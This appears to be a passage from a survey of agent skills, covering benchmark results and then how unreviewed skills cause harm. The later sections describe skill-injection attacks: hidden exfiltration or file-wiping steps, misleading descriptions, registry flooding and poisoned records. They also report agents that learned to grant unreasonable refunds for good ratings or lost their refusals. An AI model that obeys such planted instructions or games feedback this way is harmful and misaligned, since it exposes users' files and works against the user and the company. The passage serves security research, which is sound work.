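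Skills-Coach raised the pass rate on its own benchmark of 48 skills from 33.6 to 88.0 per cent. A language model scored the 29 skills that contain only instructions, using criteria such as structure and the quality of the examples. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how well the skills match those criteria rather than in what agents can do with them.

The effect of the signal is clearest in the SkillComposer results, where the trained and untrained writers differ only in training on data filtered by a verifier. When the system revised a skill for each programming problem, the untrained writer's skills raised the score by 0.1 points over using no skill, and the trained writer's raised it by 2.5. On customer service, the gains were 3.3 and 5.3. Training on the filtered data therefore accounted for nearly all of the trained writer's gain in programming and about two fifths of it in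 customer service.

Feedback that is more detailed than pass or fail helps somewhat. SkillPlumber recovered 24 of the 52 failed SkillsBench tasks with coverage labels and 19 without them. The difference was again 5 tasks in the repeated runs, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.3 to 9.7, so its true size is quite uncertain. The evidence that the labels directed the edits is firmer. In the first round, the investigator changed 52 per cent of the lines that the agent had ignored when the investigator had the labels, and 25 per cent when it didn't. It changed about the same share of the lines that the agent had followed either way.

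This feedback takes many tokens to produce. SkillPlumber used 21.5 million for each SkillsBench task it recovered, though much of that was text re-read from a cache. The effort makes sense only for a skill that people will use many times.

### New tasks and other models

Tan and colleagues revise each skill on a task and score it on that same task, much as a programmer fixes a program until it passes its tests. SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills do the same. Tan and colleagues intend this for skills that an agent will reuse on one task. Their results don't show whether a skill would help with a similar task, such as whether one that helps an agent fix the March report would also help with April's.

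SkillSmith's training and test tasks are separate but come from the same applications, and a random split can put near-copies of a task in both sets. The results show that knowledge gained from some tasks in an application helps with other tasks in the same application, which is what SkillSmith is for. They don't cover applications that the large model never explored.

Voyager's library was useful in a new Minecraft world, which had a different map but the same rules. The agent started with nothing and had to make four items it hadn't made before. It needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds per item with the library and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all 12 of its attempts at these items without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it.

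SkillRL's results on unfamiliar material are mixed. The researchers trained it on two collections of factual questions and tested it on five others. It had the best score on only one of the five, Bamboogle, where it scored 73.8 per cent and the next best system scored 54.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trained their skill writer on retail customer service and then tested it on airlines and telecoms. With a library and further revision, the agent's score rose from 68.8 to 82.5 in airlines and from 93.1 to 95.6 in telecoms. The ability to write skills therefore carried over to new fields, but because the system revised each skill while working on the test task itself, the results don't show whether a finished skill would carry over too.

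Finished skills carry over to other models, with some loss. SkillSmith's skill for Qwen3.6-27B raised Gemma-4-31B's pass rate on the normal AppWorld tasks from 17.9 to 66.1 per cent, but raised a weaker Qwen model's only from 3.1 to 23.2 per cent. Tan and colleagues gave two other models the skills that SkillPlumber had revised with GPT-5.5, and tested them on the same 52 tasks. Opus 4.8 solved 17 tasks with these skills, compared with 9 using its own first skills and 26 using skills revised from its own attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18, 9 and 22 respectively. Revision therefore adds both knowledge about the task and adjustments to how one model reads instructions. *EvoSkill* (2026), which also discovers and refines skills by analysing failures, leaves a deeper study of transfer between models and harnesses to future work.

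Scores from different papers don't show which method transfers best, or even which works best, because SkillsBench has changed. Tan and colleagues used the 87 tasks in version 1.1, while SkillRevise used an earlier set of 86 and CoEvoSkills used 85. Only 79 tasks appear in both of the first two sets, and some of those have new instructions, skills or environments. Lin and colleagues tested MUSE-Autoskill on 75 tasks and averaged its scores over five runs, while Tan and colleagues counted a task as solved after a single pass. Methods can be compared reliably only within one paper, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts.

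### Libraries in long use

There is much less evidence about what happens to a skill library over months of work. Voyager's main test lasted 160 rounds of prompting, and Tan and colleagues ran each finished skill three more times. Li found that benchmarks often report only a final score, not how the library changed. An exception is SkillFlow-Bench, in which agents discover, repair and reuse skills over a sequence of tasks. It showed that an agent can use its skills often without benefiting much from them.

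Deletion is the last step of the loop and the one these systems do least. Voyager's library only grew. SkillRL's grew from 55 skills to 100 during training, and its update rule only adds skills. None of SkillPlumber's revisions in the detailed analysis shortened a skill. SkillSmith's length limits and SkillComposer's merging restrain growth, but neither checks whether an old skill is still correct. If the bank changes its export format in June, a skill that passed every test in March will stay in the library until a report fails and a person or verifier rechecks the skill.

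## How much do skills help, and does it matter who wrote them?

Skills help most when someone who knows the task has written or chosen them and checked them before use. What researchers call *curated skills* raised the average pass rate by about 17 percentage points on SkillsBench, the benchmark behind many of the results above. Public skills made almost no difference in a test on ordinary software work. Agents that write a skill before attempting a task often do no better than they would without it.

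### The SkillsBench results

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without curated skills. The June 2026 version has 87 tasks in eight domains, which reviewers chose from 400 submissions. Each task comes with its own skills, a reference solution and a deterministic verifier. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

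The average pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent without skills to 50.5 per cent with them. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points, and average running time barely changed. The table shows some of the results. OpenHands is an open-source harness.

| Model and harness | No skills (%) | Curated skills (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
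| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Mean of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

*Normalised gain*, a measure from research on physics teaching, is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

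g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without).

In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 could have gained at most 100 − 51.5 = 48.5 points. It gained 67.3 − 51.5 = 15.8 points, so g = 15.8 / 48.5, or 32.6 per cent. That is above the average normalised gain, although its gain in points is slightly below average. The measure is fairer to models that already do well, but it can give very different results the same score. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent and a rise from 10 to 55 per cent are both normalised gains of 50 per cent, but only the second would change what a user could rely on the agent to do.

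Skills can also make up for a weaker model. GLM 5.1 passed 58.4 per cent of runs with skills, more than GPT-5.5 passed without them in either harness.

### Which tasks gain most

The gains were very uneven across tasks. On the ten tasks that gained most, pass rates rose by an average of 67 points. Those ten tasks account for nearly half of the overall 16.6-point gain (10 × 67 / 87 ≈ 7.7 points).

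In several tasks, the agent lacked one specific piece of knowledge. In one, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they made up thresholds and passed 1.9 per cent of runs. With a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5 per cent. The pass rate on a task about hedge funds' regulatory filings rose from 0 to 68.5 per cent with a skill that explained where to find the filings and how to compare them between quarters.

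The first version of SkillsBench, published in February 2026, sorted 84 tasks into 11 domains, and the results by domain fit this pattern.

| Domain | No skills (%) | Curated skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2 | 86.1 | 51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 20.8 | 44.0 | 23.2 |
| Natural science | 23.1 | 44.9 | 21.9 |
| Energy | 29.5 | 47.5 | 17.9 |
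| Office work | 24.7 | 42.5 | 17.8 |
| Finance | 12.5 | 27.6 | 15.1 |
| Media production | 23.8 | 37.6 | 13.9 |
| Robotics | 20.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 41.3 | 47.3 | 6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4 | 38.9 | 4.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models gain least where their training data already covered the subject well. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but the domains averaged fewer than eight tasks each, so one or two tasks could change a domain's result substantially. In the June version, the task with the largest gain, from 1.9 to 94.4 per cent, is in software engineering.

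The number of skills supplied with a task also seems to matter. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. The three groups had similar pass rates without skills, so the tasks with many skills weren't simply harder. But nobody varied the number of skills on the same task, and a task that needs five skills probably has more steps at which to fail. Skills with the longest instructions added only 0.7 points, compared with 14.5 to 21.5 for shorter ones, but the 0.7 figure comes from only five tasks.

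Large bundles may cause problems partly because their skills are hard to coordinate. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept each task's skills fixed and varied the instructions for combining them. On tasks with five or six skills, telling the agent which files each step depended on raised pass rates by 3 to 12 points more than a plan divided into stages did. The study had only 11 such tasks, so the difference amounts to a few runs.

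### Skills that go unused, and skills that do harm

Agents don't always open a skill, even one made for the task. The share of runs in which an agent opened one ranged from 46.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 99.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The share also depended heavily on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90.4 per cent of runs in Gemini CLI but only 54.0 per cent in OpenHands. In OpenHands, it passed 68.7 per cent of the runs in which it opened a skill. Its pass rate in the other runs, calculated from the published totals, was about 34 per cent, almost exactly the same as with no skills installed. The comparison isn't controlled, since the model may open skills more readily on tasks it can do, but it suggests that unopened skills account for much of the difference in performance between the two harnesses.

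Opening a skill isn't enough to ensure success, though. Claude Opus 4.7 opened skills more often in OpenHands than in Claude Code, but passed fewer runs (53.1 per cent compared with 61.2 per cent). *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) likewise found that choosing the correct skill didn't guarantee success, and that an agent could sometimes get useful guidance from a related skill other than the intended one.

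Some skills make results worse. In the February version, 16 of 84 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, and the largest drop was 39.3 points. For the June version, Li and colleagues read trajectories from tasks where skills lowered performance and found three recurring patterns. A skill could lead the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would do, replace a better approach that the model would have taken by itself, or require a framework that the agent couldn't debug.

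These explanations are useful to skill authors, but the losses they are meant to explain are small. The largest loss the researchers list is 7.4 points, which is four of the 54 runs (18 × 3) that each task had per condition. Two of the tasks they cite did worse by a single run. Chance could produce differences this small.

A skill's effect also depends on which agent uses it. Cheng and colleagues ran the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine configurations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be noise, but the trajectories also show that some agents struggled to carry out or adapt a procedure that others could use. This is a reason to test a skill with the model and harness that will run it.

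### Skills that agents write before the task

The June version of SkillsBench also tests whether an agent can replace the curated skills with its own. In one session, an agent receives the task, its files and only one skill, Anthropic's skill-creator. The agent must write skills for this type of task without solving it. A fresh agent then attempts the task with those skills.

Pass rates fell in all three configurations tested. The table also shows results from Tan and colleagues, whose agents likewise wrote a first skill before attempting the task. That study used the same 87 tasks but a different authoring method and a single run per task.

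| Study | Model and harness | No skill (%) | Agent's own skill (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | −8.1 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | −11.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | −11.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Codex | 44.8 | 40.2 | −4.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 36.8 | 39.1 | +2.3 |
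| Tan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenHands | 40.2 | 34.5 | −5.7 |

Curated skills raised pass rates in the first three configurations by 18.2, 19.7 and 24.8 percentage points. Neither study found much benefit from a skill written in one pass, but they report different amounts of harm.

Li and colleagues looked for causes in a small set of trajectories, mostly from tasks where the conditions gave very different results, and found three.

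1. **The solver didn't use the skills.** In 10 of 12 trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned them.
2. **Writing the skill got in the way of the task.** In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. On a task that involved converting a 3D model, the first agent produced a correct file in a temporary folder, as a by-product of its research, and the trial ended before the second agent had produced anything.
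3. **The skill contained a confident mistake.** One skill asserted that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres and included a script that converted the units. The agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption.

The audit leaves much of the fall unexplained. An unread skill can explain why an agent didn't improve, but it shouldn't make the agent do worse than it would with no skill. The shared trial can't explain the results in Codex and Gemini CLI either, because there the researchers generated the skills beforehand. Some runs are also missing. If they count as failures, as the fixed denominator of 87 tasks suggests, they could explain up to 1.1 points of the fall for Codex and 3.1 for Gemini CLI. The 3D scan is also a less clear example than it seems, because the benchmark's maintainers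 changed the verifier ten days later to accept the answer in millimetres too.

The clearest success for a self-generated skill is weak evidence that such skills help in general. On a task to fix a web page whose layout jumped around, the agent scored 100 per cent with its own skill and zero with the curated one. But the agent had written its skill inside the test environment, and the skill named the faulty components and every identifier that the verifier would check, so it was an answer key for that task and of little use on any other web page.

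### Why the fall was smaller in February

In the February version, self-generated skills lowered pass rates by an average of only 1.3 points. Results ranged from a gain of 1.4 points with Claude Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 points with GPT-5.2.

The February and June figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that models have become worse at writing skills. In February, the same agent wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task in one session. Everything it had written or learned was already in its context window, so it couldn't fail to find the skill. In June, a separate agent had to find and open a folder, without any of the first agent's reasoning. The models, tasks and number of runs also changed. The June experiment is closer to how people use skills, since the point of a skill is to pass knowledge to a session that doesn't already have it.

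### How the design affects the comparison

Several choices in SkillsBench widen the gap between curated and self-generated skills.

The agents that wrote their own skills could inspect the task's environment but were told not to solve the task, so they had no failed attempt to learn from. This makes self-generated skills look worse than they would in a system that learns from experience. One such system, MUSE-Autoskill, scored higher on SkillsBench tasks when it used its own skills.

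The curated skills, by contrast, closely matched their tasks. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality. On their 12-point scale, the benchmark's skills average 10.1 and public skills 6.2. Their rules forbid skills that contain a task's answers, and an automated check looks for leaks, but each skill still suits its task far better than one found on a registry would. The results therefore overstate the benefit a typical user can expect. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, most of Claude's gain on these tasks disappeared once it had to find suitable skills itself. The same caution applies to a result from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, quoted in *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). LangChain's coding agents completed 82 per cent of tasks with skills and 9 per cent without.

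Reviewers also ran each proposed task with and without its skills, and rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. This raises the measured gain from curated skills, because it excludes tasks where the skills made no difference. It probably also puts self-generated skills at a disadvantage. If a task is in the benchmark because models don't know the procedure, a model will have trouble writing a skill that describes it.

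A few other design choices favored the self-generated skills, and correcting for them would make those skills look even worse. The agents that wrote skills could see the environment in which the task would be graded, which allowed the leak in the web-page task. Claude Code also ran at a higher effort setting in the self-generated condition than in the baseline.

The direction of the result is therefore believable for an agent that writes a skill from a task description without testing it, but the size of the gap is specific to SkillsBench.

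### Public skills in ordinary software work

For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from skills instead of tasks. They chose 98 public software engineering skills and paired each with a real GitHub project. A language model read each skill and wrote ten requirements for project changes that the skill should help with, and a model then wrote tests for each requirement. Agents attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it in each of four configurations, which gave 98 × 10 × 4 = 3,920 pairs of runs.

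Agents passed an average of 76.6 per cent of tests without skills and 76.9 per cent with them. In 69 per cent of pairs, the skill did not change the test results. This is a strong negative finding because the design should have favoured the skills. The requirements came from the skills' own content, and a command loaded the full text at the start, so the agent couldn't overlook it.

Of the 98 skills, 4 had a statistically significant benefit, 2 had a statistically significant harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. At a 5 per cent threshold, up to about five would pass the test by chance even if no skill had any effect, so these six results need other evidence. There is some for the most helpful skill, which covers viper, a library that manages a program's settings. It raised the share of tests passed from 59.6 to 77.3 per cent and helped in all four configurations. Without it, half the runs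 never added the library and wrote their own substitute. The most harmful skill, on asynchronous programming, cut the share of tests passed by 17.0 points. Agents followed its templates instead of the task's explicit instructions and put required files in the wrong place.

Han and colleagues also found that 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in another with the same model. They take this as evidence that a skill's value depends on the configuration. But the effects are so close to zero that many skills would switch between helping and hurting by chance.

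The result may differ so much from SkillsBench because the agents already passed three quarters of the tests and the skills covered common programming tools that models already handle well. Limited room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference, because 35 of the ineffective skills had starting scores below 80 per cent, and 20 of those scores moved by less than two points. Ten requirements per skill are also too few to detect a small benefit. Still, a developer who installs a popular programming skill should probably expect no visible change.

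Choosing skills better would help somewhat. Cheng and colleagues took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and found public alternatives for each among 37,596 marketplace skills. In 23 per cent of cases, a lower-ranked candidate did better than the one a search ranked most relevant. Ranking candidates by whether they supported the operations the task required raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4 to 6 points. That gain is consistent with three or four extra successes in 69 runs per configuration, so the method looks promising but unproven.

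### Evidence from SkillLearnBench

Zhong and colleagues designed SkillLearnBench to compare ways of generating skills. It has 20 tasks, each in several versions with different data, for 100 versions in total. For each task, a model writes skills after seeing the task and one version of it. The same agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempts all the versions with those skills. Seventeen of the tasks are adapted from SkillsBench, so the two benchmarks are only partly independent.

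The researchers had six models write skills using each of four methods. In one-shot generation, the model writes the skill in a single pass. With self-feedback, it tries the task, reviews its attempt and revises the skill. With teacher feedback, it can question a second model that has access to the human-written skills. The fourth method follows the process in skill-creator.

| Condition | Tasks passed (%) | Generated skills the agent used (%) |
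|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2 | – |
| One-shot | 30.4 | 71.0 |
| Self-feedback | 31.1 | 66.9 |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5 | 60.2 |
| Skill-creator | 27.3 | 84.5 |
| Human-written skills | 74.5 | 87.7 |

All four methods helped, including one-shot generation, which seems to contradict SkillsBench. The choice of tasks explains at least some of the difference. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without skills and solved at least once with the human-written ones. When the starting score is 10 per cent, a bad skill can't lower it much, but a partly correct one can raise it a lot. Tan and colleagues used 50 of the 100 versions with agents that wrote their own first skills, and found gains of only 4 to 8 points.

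Generated skills perform much worse than human-written ones in both benchmarks. Self-feedback, the best method on average, scored 31.1 per cent, closing about 33 per cent of the gap between the baseline (10.2 per cent) and human-written skills (74.5 per cent). The best single result, 38.8 per cent from one-shot generation by Sonnet 4.6, closed 45 per cent of the gap. A stronger model didn't reliably write better skills, as Opus 4.6 scored 28.2 per cent with the same method.

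The generated skills lacked steps that every version of a task needed. They covered only about 40 per cent of the key points that a judge had drawn from the human-written skills, the task and a successful run. This measure favours the human-written skills, but the scores on new data support the same conclusion. The generated skills did about as well on unseen versions of a task as on the version used to write them, so they hadn't been fitted too closely to one example. The skill-creator skills were used most but had the lowest average score, so frequent use didn't make up for the missing steps. Almost all the generated skills contained only instructions, while a third of the human-written ones included scripts.

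Results varied by type of work. On office tasks such as filling in court forms, pass rates rose from zero to between 31 and 54 per cent. But on a small group of tasks that involved sorting files and controlling a simulated heating system, all four methods did worse than using no skill.

### What a verifier adds

Most systems that report large gains from self-generated skills test each skill and then keep, revise or discard it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved fewer SkillsBench tasks with its first drafts of skills than with no skill, but far more after it revised them using the verifier's feedback. Repeated runs of the finished skills showed that extra attempts account for only part of that improvement.

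Testing skills can produce a gain even if the model doesn't get better at writing them. Suppose a model drafts one skill for each of nine tasks. Three raise the pass rate by 30 points, three have no effect, and three lower it by 30, so the average effect is zero. If a verifier identifies the three harmful drafts and the system discards them, the average across the nine tasks becomes 3 × 30 / 9 = 10 points. An agent that writes one draft and must use it can't discard a harmful one.

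A verifier also provides information that the author didn't have. Rereading the skill wouldn't have given the agent a reason to doubt its assumption that its 3D scan was in millimetres, but a failed test would have. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar difference when they extended two of their methods to four rounds on office tasks. With self-feedback, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply, while with teacher feedback it rose steadily. But the teacher could read the human-written skills, so it was passing on some of what people knew. And across all tasks and models, with fewer rounds, teacher feedback did slightly worse than self-feedback.

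The people who wrote the SkillsBench skills could also test them. Contributors supplied each task with a working solution and a verifier, and reviewers tried the skills on agents before accepting them. Li and colleagues didn't ask people to write a skill in one pass from the task description alone, so their comparison can't separate the effect of human authorship from the effects of knowing the answer and testing the result. On tasks that MUSE-Autoskill could already sometimes do, its own tested skills did slightly better than the human-written ones.

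## How can an unreviewed skill do harm?

An unreviewed skill is one that no person or process independent of its author has examined before use. An agent handles it like any other skill, following the instructions in SKILL.md and running the scripts with whatever files, network connections and passwords the harness lets it reach. If a downloaded skill for monthly bank reports includes a step that sends a copy of the bank export to an outside address, the agent may well take that step, because it is supposed to follow the skill's instructions.

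### Why an agent can't treat a skill as untrusted data

Prompt injection in a web page puts commands where there should only be information, so defences can treat any command there as suspect. Some mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Others train the model to ignore commands in such text, and the strictest settle the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, argue that these defences don't suit skills, because a skill consists of instructions and is meant to change the plan. The agent has to work out which instructions are bad, and it may not be able to tell from the text alone. In one of their examples, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. This is a sensible rule if the user's company runs the server, but if a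 stranger runs it, the rule is a way to steal the files.

Attackers can also hide harmful instructions in a skill. Users are less likely to notice them there than in an email, because few users read an installed skill closely.

An unreviewed skill can do harm through the code in its scripts, as an ordinary malicious software package does, or through a single sentence of plain English. Scanners can look for suspicious code, and a digital signature can show that nobody has altered a package since its publisher signed it. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) notes that a signature check reveals nothing about how a model will interpret a skill's description. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes the risk as neither pure code nor pure prompt.

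A harmful written instruction is less reliable than a harmful program because it works only if the model reads and follows it. Experiments on skills therefore report how often attacks succeed. Scripts avoid some of this uncertainty because an agent can run one without reading it, so the model may never see the harmful code.

Badhe and Tiwari describe what an attacker could do even if the model, the harness and the operating system all work as intended. The attacker could publish a new skill, alter an existing one, write a description that misleads agents, or release a harmful update. Their scheme follows a skill through writing, storage, search, selection, execution and later changes. Each stage relies on what the previous stage passed on. A planner that selects a skill by its description, for instance, depends on the author having described it honestly. The same harm can occur without an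 attacker, if the author was careless or if an agent wrote the skill from its own experience.

### A hostile author

The simplest attack is to add a harmful step to a useful skill. The skill still does its advertised job, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect it.

The author can also write the description so that the agent prefers this skill to others. Badhe and Tiwari's examples are false claims of certification or popularity, promises that data never leaves the user's computer, and understated permissions. Flooding a registry with near-copies of a skill makes it more likely that a search will return one of them. In one test in *Surviving the Router* (2026), a hostile skill could still rank first in a search after the researchers added 780 skills on similar subjects.

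Schmotz and colleagues measured how often agents obey a hostile skill by inserting harmful instructions into 23 skills for work such as editing documents and handling payments. Thirty of the instructions were ones no agent should ever carry out, such as wiping the user's files, or encrypting them and sending the password to the attacker. Another 41 were harmful or not depending on context, like the backup rule. The researchers paired the instructions with ordinary user requests to make 202 test cases. They tested OpenAI's models in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Google's in Gemini CLI.

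The table shows how often agents carried out the plainly harmful instructions. For the last column, the researchers tried each instruction at five places in the same file and counted it as carried out if the agent obeyed at least once.

| Model | One attempt (%) | At least once in five positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 72.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 66.7 |
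| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

The two columns use different sets of instructions and different judge models, so small differences between them mean little. The larger differences suggest that an attacker who can try several versions of a skill will often find one that works.

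Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem. The table supports this only in part. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, did best, but Opus 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The backup rule is a better argument for their conclusion, because even a very capable model can't know whether a server is legitimate unless someone tells it.

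For instructions that depend on context, the rates ranged from 41.0 per cent with Haiku 4.5 to 79.0 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Not all of these cases are failures, because the agents had no rule on whether the action was allowed. The researchers therefore also tested agents with a written policy that forbade it. Averaged over three models, the policy cut the rate from 46.8 to 26.1 per cent, so the agents still broke an explicit rule in about a quarter of cases. Claude's relatively low rates may partly reflect general caution, since the Claude models didn't carry out the action more often when a policy explicitly allowed it.

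Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker controlled more of the skill. When attackers could also add a sentence to the description, the same three models broke the policy in 43.7 per cent of cases, nearly as often as they had carried out the instruction with no policy. The harness loads descriptions at startup, so that sentence reaches the model even if the agent never opens the skill. Moving the harmful part into a script raised the success rate from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent for context-dependent instructions and from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent for plainly harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without checking it.

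These simple attacks were not tailored to a particular model. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that a later method succeeded 89 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2 in Codex, on 25 tasks from Skill-Inject. GPT-5.2's rate of 18.3 per cent in the table comes from a different set of tasks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the original figures understate what a determined attacker could do. *SkillSecurer* also cites success rates of 34 to 57 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another study. No rerun of Skill-Inject on newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra appears to have been published, so its percentages describe only the models of late 2025.

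### A careless author

An author who means no harm can publish a dangerous skill by leaving a secret in it. Suppose the author of the bank-report skill pastes an access key into a script so that it can download the export. Anyone who later gets the folder can use the key. Researchers have found leaked credentials in public skill repositories, as well as skills that gain more access than they should have (*SkillJect*, 2026).

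Unnecessary permissions may cause no harm for months. An author who gets tired of approving commands during testing might list the command line in allowed-tools and forget to remove it. Nobody notices, because the skill's reports still come out correctly. If a supplier then sends an invoice containing a prompt injection, the agent can run the attacker's command without first asking the user, who might have stopped it. Badhe and Tiwari class the request for unnecessary permissions as an attack, but the list of permissions looks the same whether its author was hostile or careless.

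A script can also be safe with the author's own files but unsafe with other people's. For example, a script that unpacks archives may work correctly until someone supplies one designed to write files outside the intended folder. Testing the script on the author's own files wouldn't reveal this problem, because none of those files are malicious.

### An agent that writes the harmful skill itself

Agents also write code with this kind of fault and then reuse it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for cases in which an agent's efforts to improve itself make it less safe. One experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless but might lead the agent to write and save a small program. The second was similar, but careless use of such a program would be dangerous, for example when unpacking an archive that might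 be hostile. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. In 34.5 per cent of all cases the saved program was faulty, and in 31 per cent the program was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

In another case, an agent wrote a program that removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details from customer records. The program was adequate for that job, but the agent later made the mistake of reusing it on medical records. There, the program left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

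An agent that learns from success may learn the wrong lesson if its measure of success is poor. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past actions and the ratings customers gave them. It behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it had come to associate refunds with good ratings and no longer behaved safely. The researchers also wrote 40 similar histories, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In more than 60 per cent of cases, several of the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the behaviour that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the company. None of the models did so without the history.

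These histories were memories, not skills. When Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat them as references rather than rules, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. This suggests that skills could be more harmful than memories, because a skill is meant to tell the agent what to do and can't easily carry that instruction.

Learning from ordinary work can also weaken a model's refusals. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise its strategies over three rounds of routine software repairs. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and produced the harmful code for 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that agents rely too much on past experience, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

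An agent can also save someone else's harmful code or instructions as its own. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Of the six models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the one that refused most often did so only 7.3 per cent of the time.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows harmful material from the task where an agent meets it to a later session. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up an automatic step that sends a project's private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installs the same step.

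The researchers built 525 tasks, arranged in 25 sequences of 21. Each sequence alternated three blocks of malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the system updated its skills after every block. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session that kept only the skill library, so any additional harm there had to come from the skills. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with several methods of writing skills, in 21 combinations.

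All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills. In 19, the agent retrieved one in the new session, and in 15 it did harm there, or 14 according to a second judge model. With EvoSkill, a method that develops skills by analysing failures, the agents did harm in 25 to 31 per cent of the final tasks. Some other cases were slight, such as one in which the agent did harm in 2 of its 75 final tasks, compared with 1 without skills. Another method, SkillOpt, also produced unsafe skills, but none of the four agents did harm with it in the new session.

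The malicious tasks seem to have been mainly responsible, because when the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. The study's main weakness is that every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which completed between 44 and 65 per cent of the malicious tasks even without skills. A model that refused more of them would have had fewer harmful successes to save.

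### Poisoned records

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the attacker gave the agent harmful tasks. An attacker may need much less than that if a system learns from many people's records, as SkillClaw does. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker is an ordinary user of such a system, who can read the public skills and contribute some records but can't edit a skill or see anyone else's records.

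The researchers mixed 3 poisoned records with 27 clean ones and had a model revise a spreadsheet skill using all 30. They checked whether the revised skill contained instructions to leak data, delete source files, install software from an untrusted source or turn off safety checks. It did in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw (91 per cent) and in 369 of 600 with Trace2Skill (61.5 per cent), which analyses each record separately before combining the lessons. Of the six models tested with SkillClaw, GPT-5.4 added harmful instructions least often, but still did so in 70 per cent of trials.

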